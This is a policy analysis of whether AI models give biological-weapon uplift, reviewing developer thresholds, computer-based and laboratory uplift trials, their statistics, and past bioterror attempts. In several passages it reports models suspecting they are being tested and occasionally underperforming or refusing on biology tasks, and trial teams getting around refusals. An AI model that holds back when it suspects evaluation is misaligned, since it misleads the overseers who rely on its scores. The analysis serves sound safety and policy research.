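Anthropic released the most recent pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. They again share one underlying model, with strong biology safeguards on Fable (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic again decided that the model does not reach CB-2. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees but wants to know what result would have changed the decision. He describes Anthropic's method as collecting a great deal of data and then going by "vibes", and worries that a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous model without any single card showing cause for alarm.

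### Hands-on skill and self-grading

The most common criticism of model-only tests is that they leave out hands-on skill, because multiple-choice questions can't show whether a person can keep a cell culture alive. Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. It wrote in 2025 that it needed to know more than how a model performs on a quiz, and that it would worry less if every novice failed for lack of practical skill. It has therefore run trials with people, including a very small one in a laboratory. In the Mythos 5.1 card, it calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and also gives weight to specialists' reports.

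Another criticism is that developers assess their own models. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations in-house, and one of its executives, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination. Anthropic's defence is that outsiders take part. SecureBio helped to build several of the tests, and Deloitte's specialists probed Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the 5.2 model before release. But Anthropic still decides what to conclude from these groups' tests and opinions.

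MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, wants Anthropic to work with third parties on new CB-2 tests, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. As far as it knew, the newest automated CB-2 test was from May. Anthropic can also change the threshold, and the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. A company might change a threshold for good reasons, such as better understanding, but a government that tied a pause to CB-2 would want someone other than the company to set the threshold.

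Developers that grade their own models are not always lenient. Anthropic has treated models as CB-1 without proof that they had reached that threshold, and has put extra restrictions on models it judged to be below CB-2, although it lost goodwill among customers both times. But none of these decisions meant stopping development, and the incentive to be lenient would be strongest if crossing a threshold did.

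A newer problem, which also affects tests by outsiders, is that models may suspect they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. If a model holds back when it suspects a test, its score will understate what it knows. Anthropic found that versions of Mythos 5 and 5.1 with the safeguards removed for testing occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though it did not think this affected its conclusions.

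### Which threshold a pause could still affect

Anthropic already takes precautions as if its largest models had crossed the known-weapons threshold, and OpenAI does the same for several of its models. A pause on training would leave all of them in use. By the developers' own classification, it would mainly delay reaching CB-2, the threshold that concerns well-resourced teams trying to make new weapons. People who support a pause now because chatbots might help an untrained person reproduce a known virus are worried about an ability that existing models may already have.

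This argument has two limits. First, developers have treated models as CB-1 without establishing that they are. If today's models give novices little help, a pause could still prevent the first model that gives them a lot. Second, CB-1 is a minimum. A model that gives a novice a 10% chance of success and a later one that gives a 30% chance would both be CB-1, and the difference between them is the marginal uplift that a pause could prevent. Knowledge tests that every frontier model already passes cannot measure that difference.

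## Trials of people planning at a computer

Trials with people get closer to measuring uplift than knowledge tests do. In the simplest kind, participants do a written task at a computer, some with a model and some with only the internet. No one handles microbes, so these trials are safe and fairly cheap. Their headline results range from no effect to a more than fourfold gain.

### Plans for an attack

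In one of the first such trials, RAND (2024) had teams of researchers play non-state attackers and plan a biological attack. It randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model from the summer of 2023. Judges scored each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale. According to the trade site AI CERTs, plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 64% of such trials. RAND concluded that the models of the time had not measurably changed the risk of an attack.

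With fifteen teams, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* notes that RAND's researchers wanted future trials to include more models and more people. The models often refused requests or gave vague answers, and AI CERTs reports that the best plan came from a team that focused on getting around refusals. The models are now three years old, so the trial is mainly of historical interest.

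*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists two other trials from 2024 with similar results. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild gain. The gain was no longer statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of outcomes measured, since a trial that measures many outcomes will usually find a few apparent gains by chance. Anthropic found no significant gain among 30 experts using Claude 3.

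Anthropic saw a much larger effect in 2025, when it gave people up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet access, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) records that each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through two contracting firms, and that Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Their plans also contained substantially fewer critical failures.

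Anthropic attributed the difference between its result and RAND's to better models. That is plausible, but Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that frustrated RAND's teams, so the two trials differed in more than the model. Gupta and colleagues describe Anthropic's statistics as purely descriptive, meaning ratios without a significance test. In a group of eight, one unusually able person can shift the average substantially.

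The 2.53 figure is also a ratio of average marks, whereas relative uplift is strictly a ratio of success rates. If the control group had averaged 20 marks out of 100, the Opus 4 group would have averaged about 51. A plan that scores 51 may be far more dangerous than one that scores 20, or both may fail because they lack an essential step.

If the ratios for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 use the same control group, people with Opus 4 scored about one and a half times as high as people with Sonnet 4. Anthropic released the two models on the same day, so this is a difference between a larger and a smaller model, and it is weak evidence of how much the next generation would add.

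### Amazon's larger trial

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a much bigger trial on a model that Amazon had not yet released. About 530 people took part, 139 of them in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, but none had finished a biology degree. Each received the profile of a fictional lone attacker with $7,500, a set weapon and target, and the aim of causing at least 100 casualties. The participants had to plan the remaining steps.

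The researchers split participants into three groups to measure how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. In biology, 49 people could use the model from the start, and 45 could use only a traditional search engine. Another 45 planned with the search engine for six hours, then had four hours on a second day to improve their plans with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

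Amazon counted a gain as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, covered at least 10% of the scoring range, and appeared for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. Biology showed no material uplift, and the researchers found less cause for concern there than in any of the other three fields. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters to address the radiological result, and the model no longer produced material uplift when the researchers repeated the tests.

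This is the best evidence so far that a 2026 model need not make novices' biological plans much better, but it is weaker evidence of no uplift at all, for two reasons. First, a rule this strict produces few false alarms but can miss a moderate gain. It would also miss a model that greatly improved new plans but did nothing for finished ones, which is a realistic case because the researchers found that the two kinds of help moved in opposite directions in at least one field. Second, the result concerns a single model, Amazon's, which may have been less helpful in biology than its rivals' models.

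The grades were also uncertain. Technical experts gave the model-assisted biology plans an average 7% chance of dispersing the weapon as intended and a 2.6% chance of causing the intended casualties. Specialists in terrorism, policing and military operations put the same chances at 25% and nearly 20%. Amazon used the lower figure in each case. Because the two groups' casualty estimates for the same plans differed by a factor of seven, a plan's score is not a measured probability of success.

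### Answers to test questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer ("in silico"). Most of the problems came from tests that developers also use on models, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some could use several leading models from 2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4. The others could search the web but had to avoid AI features, including the AI summaries in search results.

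Novices with models answered just over 17% of problems correctly, compared with about 5% for novices without them. That is an uplift of about 12 percentage points, or about three and a half times the accuracy. The study's abstract describes the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, rose from about 0.05 to about 0.21. The ratio's 95% confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the gain.

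The problems were hard for experts too, and the study had expert scores for four of the eight sets. The novices with models came out ahead on three of them:

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, no models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25% | 33% |

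The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. The comparison therefore shows that a novice with 2025 models can answer better than an expert without them, in a format that suits the models. The study did not test experts with the same models, so it does not show whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the models scored 49% by themselves, nearly twice as much as the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues think the novices had not learned to get the best out of the models, partly because they trusted them too little. Uplift could therefore keep rising during a pause in training new models, as people got better at using existing ones. The novices did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions,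 but a few of them had found some of those questions online.

Models gave novices no measurable advantage on a long virology design problem. Novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone the published paper on which the problem was based, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of the models' value on such a task lies in finding the right source, which a determined person with more time might manage without AI. The result is hard to interpret, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

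Participants in both groups were overconfident. When those with models said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without. A confident mistake matters more in a plan than on a test, because the person following the plan builds the next step on it.

### Comparing a new model with one people already have

All the trials above used a control group without AI, so they could not measure marginal uplift. Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, took a step towards measuring it in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the company's trial, which compared Beam with Kimi K3, a capable open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was already available.

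Reflection recruited 20 people with no science background and at most an undergraduate education, and assigned ten to each model, which was given a false name. The participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a known pandemic virus, using only their assigned model. An expert marked the plans against 14 requirements, and gave extra credit to plans that got further through the sequence of steps before failing.

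The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam, so the median was zero in both groups. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and the other nine in that group averaged about 1.1.

Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant. It also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift in biology, but the trial cannot show this. It had no internet-only group, so it did not measure either model's uplift over the internet. It was also too small to rule out rare successes. If one Beam user in ten could write a plan as good as the one that scored 56, a group of ten would still produce no such plan about 35% of the time. Reliably detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20% would take roughly 200 people in each group.

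Beam's low score may also partly reflect refusals. Beam did slightly better than Kimi K3 on the text-only virology questions, so it does not obviously know less. In a separate test, it refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. If refusals explain part of the gap, a user could remove some of Beam's apparent safety by retraining the downloaded model to stop refusing.

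Reflection's comparison was still the right one for its decision, because it wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to what people could already do with other open-weight models. A government considering a pause has a similar question about the next frontier model, but Beam is less capable than the leading frontier models. If every developer made the same kind of comparison, each could truthfully report a small uplift over existing models while the total uplift over the internet kept growing. Adding a third group with only the internet would show that growth.

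### Why the results disagree

The trials differ in so many ways that their results don't contradict one another. The most important difference is probably the type of task. In a test, each question counts separately, so each useful fact from a model raises the score, but one bad step can make a plan fail. Suppose a plan has 14 requirements, as many as in Reflection's marking scheme, and a novice with a model meets each one 70% of the time, independently of the others. The novice would earn about 70% of the marks on average but would meet all 14 requirements only 0.7% of the time.

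By the same calculation, if a better model raised the chance of meeting each requirement to 90%, the average mark would rise by less than a third, but the chance of meeting all 14 would rise to about 23%, more than thirty times as high. A modest gain in marks can therefore come with a large gain in complete plans, especially when novices are already close to getting everything right. The steps are not independent, so the real effect would be smaller, but small average gains are still not very reassuring.

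The trials also differ in what their control groups could use. Zhang and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues kept their control groups away from AI. This gives a clean comparison, but fewer and fewer people work without AI now that ordinary search results include AI summaries. The virology design problem suggests that a control group given the key scientific paper is a much stronger baseline than one given a search engine.

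The trials use "novice" to describe very different people. Amazon excluded people with no relevant coursework, on the grounds that they could not act on a model's advice, and people with biology degrees, who already have much of the knowledge. Reflection wanted people without any science background, and nearly all of them scored zero, so its trial could show little about differences between models. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, 47 of the 57 participants had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and some had experience testing language models. They were novices in biology but probably better than most people at using AI.

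The trials also differed in their safeguards. Anthropic removed them to measure the most its models could do, which is what matters if somebody steals a model or its filters fail. RAND's teams used models that often refused. Participants in the Scale AI and SecureBio study used models with safeguards in place, and about 90% of those with access showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. That is worrying, but some of the questions came from tests that deliberately leave out explicitly hazardous material, so the models had less reason to refuse.

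Together, these trials are best read as showing that models from 2025 clearly help novices answer biology questions and probably help them write better plans. How much the plans improve depends heavily on the model and on how the plans are marked. No trial with enough participants to be useful has measured the gain from one generation of models to the next.

### What a plan on paper shows

A trial in which nobody can write a sound plan is somewhat reassuring, because an attack normally requires one. The reassurance is limited because participants had between a few hours and two days, while a real attacker might have months. They also had to finish the plan in one go, whereas an attacker could try a step, see it fail and go back to the model for advice.

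A good plan is weaker evidence of danger than its score suggests. Anthropic acknowledges that written trials don't test tacit knowledge, access to materials, or whether a person would persist. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a large gap between using AI to describe a dangerous design and carrying it out, particularly for people without expertise. Graders also cannot check their scores against real results, because nobody may carry out the plans.

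Suppose that Anthropic's ratio of 2.53 applied to the chance of writing a workable plan, which is a generous assumption, and that this chance was 10% without a model. A model would raise it to about 25%. If each of the other four stages of an attempt had a 40% chance of success with or without a model, as in the invented example from the start, the overall chance would rise from about 0.26% to about 0.65%. The relative uplift is still 2.53, but the absolute uplift is only about 0.4 percentage points.

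That calculation assumes that a model helps only with planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) can test that assumption, which a written trial can't, because it is a randomised trial of novices on five hands-on laboratory tasks.

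## Trials of novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran this trial between June and August 2025. It is the largest published trial of whether chatbots help beginners with hands-on biology. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, earlier laboratory studies were rare, and they were short or had ten or fewer participants.

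### Eight weeks at the bench

The 153 participants were adults from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates. Half studied a biological science and a third studied another science or technical subject, but the typical participant scored only 3 or 4 out of 30 on a survey of laboratory experience. The researchers paid them by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the study.

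An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups could search the web, watch YouTube, use online textbooks and read forums, but could not post questions or message anyone. The model group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added when they came out. The models ran without safety classifiers, a kind of output filter. For the internet group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. Four people in that group later admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

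All participants took a four-hour course in using language models before random assignment. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks model a viral reverse genetics workflow, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate.

Participants received an objective for each task but no instructions, and were trained only in safety. They had to find a method themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial started, the researchers registered its main outcome, which was completing all three tasks they considered the core of the workflow.

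### Four people against five

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). One more success in the model group would have made the two rates practically equal. A test of whether models helped gave p = 0.759. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

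The interval is wide because far fewer people completed the core tasks than the researchers had assumed. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap of that size 90% of the time. Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

The statistical power of a trial is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The table gives the power of a trial with 76 people per group, assuming that 6.6% of people succeed without a model. The calculation uses a one-sided test at the 5% level and the normal approximation.

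| Success rate with models | Ratio to the internet group | Chance of detecting the gain | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 1.4 | 15% | about 1,300 |
| 13.2% | 2 | 39% | about 250 |
| 20% | 3 | 80% | 76 |

The trial could reliably detect only a rise to about 20%, or roughly a tripling. If models had doubled a novice's chance of success, a trial of this size would have missed it about three times in five. In a similar calculation after the trial, the researchers estimated a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%).

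The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one. It surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict it. The data don't support the common summary of the trial, that "AI gave novices no uplift in the lab."

### Signs of a smaller gain

Success rates were higher on individual tasks, which makes the two groups easier to compare. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant when all 153 participants were counted. The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts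 rather than four.

This is suggestive, but the researchers tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If models had no effect and the tasks were independent, at least one of the four would produce a p-value of 0.059 or lower about a fifth of the time. Leaving out people with poor attendance can also distort a comparison, because someone might stop coming when a model keeps giving bad advice. That probably matters little here, since the two groups lost almost the same number of people.

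The researchers later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. For completing all three core tasks, they estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

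The pooled analysis was not in the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. But it uses far more of the data, and 1.4 is probably the best single estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices with laboratory work.

In the invented attempt with five stages, a better plan alone raised the overall chance of success from about 0.26% to 0.65%. If models also made success in the laboratory 1.4 times as likely, as in this estimate, the overall chance would rise to about 0.9%. The relative uplift would be about 3.6, but the absolute uplift would be less than one percentage point.

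The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people had to complete the steps in order, so a single early advantage can show up several times. In a separate analysis that accounted for the order, the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

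Partial progress matters because a person stuck near the end may succeed with more time, but it does not guarantee success. On one core task, the model group was ahead at every step except the last, and slightly fewer of its members finished the task.

### What held the participants back

People without AI did better at cell culture than the researchers had expected. Scientists normally learn it from a mentor, because it requires careful handling and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it with no teacher. Evidently, the need for tacit knowledge does not stop every beginner, and some of that knowledge can be learned online.

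Videos may teach laboratory work better than text. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This comparison slightly understates how many people preferred AI, because they could split their votes among several models. But between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

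Bad advice from the models was another obstacle. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. On one of the core tasks, people with models made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. A novice often can't tell a good answer from a bad one, as an expert might, and does not know what to ask next.

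SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so novices were held back by more than a lack of tacit knowledge.

The case for a pause depends heavily on whether bad advice or lack of hand skill was the bigger obstacle. If wrong answers were the main obstacle in 2025, developers could reduce it further with each better-trained generation of models, and a pause would prevent that added uplift. If the main obstacle was clumsy hands and poor judgment, it would limit a text model's help however much the model knew. The analysis of the conversations gives some support to bad advice as the main obstacle, but nobody has measured how many of the failures would have been successes with correct advice.

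### Los Alamos and the UK institute

Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, ran a much smaller study, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten of its employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory spent about three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, and the other five could use the internet but no AI.

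On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 got through all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time. Everyone who failed could try again, and after the second attempt four people with o1 and three without had got through. A laboratory test confirmed the protein for three of the four with o1 and two of the three without.

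The staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't reflect how people would do working alone. The Los Alamos researchers concluded that the task was too easy to be a good test, because most of the control group could do it.

The researchers' notes on how people used the AI are more informative. In early sessions, volunteers were distracted by a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to fix the problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

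The researchers argue that uplift studies should not rely on statistical significance at all, because people differ too much and the trials are too small. They would rather record in detail where and how a model helps. That is sensible for finding where a safeguard would work, and their notes suggest one place, the instructions for operating equipment. But a decision about a pause requires knowing how large the uplift is, and careful observation of ten people can't show that.

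The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has reported more worrying results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research covering more than 30 systems. AISI found that non-experts using a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI tested this in a real laboratory. It also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were significantly more helpful than experts with PhDs at working out why an experiment had failed.

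These findings conflict less with Active Site's than they appear to. The fivefold figure is for writing a protocol, a task closer to those in the trials at a computer than to those in Active Site's trial. Testing a protocol in a laboratory shows that the instructions are sound, but a novice may still be unable to follow them. The ratio also doesn't give the absolute uplift.

Novices' success at hard tasks with a model does not by itself show uplift, because they might have succeeded without it. In Active Site's trial, more than half the people without AI also succeeded at a task that experts had expected to be hard for them. The comparison with PhD-level experts is more significant, because Karnofsky's proposed test used an expert's help as a rough limit on a model's. If models already give better troubleshooting advice than such experts, that limit no longer holds, at least for help a person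 can get by describing a problem in words.

### Whether the trial understates the danger

Novices may be the wrong people to study, because trained scientists seem to get more out of AI than the participants in Active Site's trial did. The Active Site researchers suggest one reason is that someone with a few years of training can ask better questions, notice wrong answers and act on good ones. None of the laboratory trials described here included trained scientists.

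However, most of Active Site's participants were studying science, and those who took a reasoning test at the end of the study averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the norm of 100. Their backgrounds are close to the "basic STEM backgrounds" in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, so the trial is a reasonable test of help with known weapons.

Each additional standard deviation on the reasoning test nearly doubled a person's odds of success at cell culture, about the same effect as access to models, which multiplied the odds by about 1.8. If most people who try to make a weapon are cleverer or better trained than average, their chances of success will be higher than 6.6% with or without a model.

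The trial has almost no bearing on CB-2, the novel-weapons threshold that a pause would mainly delay models from reaching. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, accepts that it directly addresses only the danger from novices. A null result with students should therefore not reassure anyone about teams of professionals. The co-author thinks trials with expert teams would be considerably harder, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and studying potentially dangerous work needs more oversight. These difficulties are a reason to start designing such trials now.

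The trial was also short. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory over eight weeks and could not study the tasks at home, while a determined attacker could spend a year. People with models moved faster, so more of them might have finished in a longer trial. The internet group would also have improved, so the gap could have grown or shrunk.

A trial in which more of the internet group finished would be more informative. If 30% had finished, a trial with 76 people per group could have reliably detected a rise to about 49%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

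Some participants made poor use of the models. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph can be the easiest way to describe a failed experiment. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, or fragments of words. A four-hour course may be too short to teach people how to get good answers from a model.

The researchers reply that people who used the models more did not do better, which suggests that more use would not have helped much. But their evidence is weak. In cell culture, heavier users had 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit is possible. People are also getting more used to AI every year, and other companies build tools that make models easier to use in a laboratory. Existing models may therefore provide some of the uplift that the trial missed, and a pause would not prevent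 that.

In other respects the trial was easier than real life. Participants had a working laboratory, a stock of materials and no reason to hide. They practised each skill separately and never had to combine them into one project. These conditions raised the success rate of both groups, so 6.6% probably overestimates how often a lone novice would succeed without AI. The conditions affect the ratio between the groups less, but it could still be too high or too low, because a model might be more or less useful for setting up a laboratory than for working in one. The METR post concludes that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

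The hardest objection to answer is that the trial tested old models. Most participants worked mainly with models released before July 2025, and developers have since released several more generations. Specialised biology assistants have also improved, and the researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Newer models' higher test scores, however, are a poor guide to what a trial would find now. One of the models in the trial, o3, had already outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet its users showed no significant gain on the core tasks.

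There do not appear to be any published results from laboratory trials of novices using 2026 models. Reflection may have begun such trials in November 2026, but that is unconfirmed. Until someone reports a result, claims that current models give novices a large uplift at the bench, or that they still do not, are extrapolations.

### What a repeat trial would have to find

If a new trial repeated Active Site's design with current models and the model group did much better, it would support the claim that AI raises the chance of success. The METR post gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift. That would raise the success rate from a baseline of 6.6% to about 22%, and a trial with 76 people per group would detect it about 86% of the time.

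That would be a serious finding, but to measure marginal uplift, the repeat trial would also need a third group using the best open-weight model. A pause would have the most direct support if participants using the newest frontier model clearly outperformed that group at finishing the whole sequence, not only the early steps.

If 15% of people succeeded with the open-weight model and 22% with the new one, reliably detecting the difference would take about 380 people in each of three groups, or more than 1,100 in all. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, the larger trial would cost about $14 million, though probably less because most of the costs are fixed. That is a lot for a single study in this field, but very little compared with the cost of halting frontier training.

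Even that trial would cover only existing models, so the best evidence for a pause would be a series of trials in which the uplift grows with each generation. If the uplift over the internet rose from 1.4 times with mid-2025 models to two and then three times with later ones, there would be good reason to expect the next generation to add more. If large trials kept finding about 1.4 times, the case for a pause based on novices would be weak, although a case based on experts might remain.

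The METR post proposes running such trials about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that developers run on each model. Developers have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The co-author considers it tolerable to run the trial after release if the chance of misuse is low and the developer can still tighten the safeguards. Developers cannot tighten the safeguards on an open-weight model once it is released, so its trial would have to come first.

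The post also recommends that developers think in advance about which results should trigger new safeguards, and the same applies to a pause. If governments and developers agree, before anyone sees the data, on how large a gain would justify a pause, it will be harder for them to explain away an unwelcome result and for people who already favour a pause to treat any small gain as proof.

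## Records of past attempts and present misuse

The best evidence on how often people try to use a biological weapon, who they are, and at which stage they fail is the small number of known attempts, because trials only show what volunteers can do in safe conditions. The best-documented attempts all happened before AI could help.

### Attempts before AI

In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh at a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. They were testing a plan to keep voters at home so that their own candidates would win a county election. At least 751 people fell ill, and nobody died. The organisers included a nurse, and the commune had its own licensed medical laboratory, so the attack took little money and no unusual skill. It worked because it only had to make people ill. Investigators did not establish that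 the outbreak was deliberate until about a year later, after Rajneesh accused his former aides.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that wanted to cause mass death, had thousands of members and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars by the early 1990s. The head of its biological work had done graduate research at Kyoto University. The sect repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax around Tokyo, but there is no record of anyone falling ill. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a CNAS study, and found problems at almost every stage, including unsuitable organisms, unreliable production and equipment that failed to spread the product. The sect had more success with chemical weapons, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people by releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway.

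The deadliest of the biological attacks by individuals or small groups came in September and October 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for decades at an American army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the training, material and laboratory, so he needed only the intent and not a sect or a fortune.

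The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people over several decades and produced weapons, although there is no confirmed case of their use in war. It also had accidents, including a 1979 anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk that killed more than 60 people.

### Expertise that does not travel on paper

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that the greatest barrier is expertise that people develop by working together and that no manual contains. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so staff have to learn how to handle them from colleagues and from failure. Secrecy makes this harder because a covert programme keeps its teams apart, limits what they can tell each other and often has to choose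 loyal people over able ones. When Soviet officials moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, experienced specialists went with it, but the work still took years.

By this account, money and published information help less than many people assume. Aum had both, as well as a trained biologist, but it still failed, and knowledge of the right method was only one of the things it lacked.

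This history is only partly reassuring about AI, however. A competent adviser would probably have caught some of Aum's mistakes, such as working with an unsuitable organism. Secrecy is also less of an obstacle for a group using a model, because it can get advice without recruiting or trusting another person. If the group downloads the model, no company can monitor how it is used. A model still cannot give people the practice that the Soviet specialists had, or fix a badly run organisation.

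### How rarely people try

Righetti (2025) writes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, that biological attacks by terrorists have historically been "very rare". He cites a review by Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), which counted 33 attacks with biological agents worldwide between 1970 and 2019. Together they killed nine people. Most of the attacks had no prospect of starting an epidemic.

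Righetti also estimates how often people would try to start one, which is a matter of judgment because nobody can count intentions. He assumes that about 150,000 people have doctorates in laboratory biology, that around 20% of them could make a virus in a laboratory, and that about 0.3 per million of those would try in a given year. That gives one attempt about every 110 years. People with less training are far more numerous, but he thinks they are less able and less likely to try. Including them raises the rate to one attempt about every 60 years.

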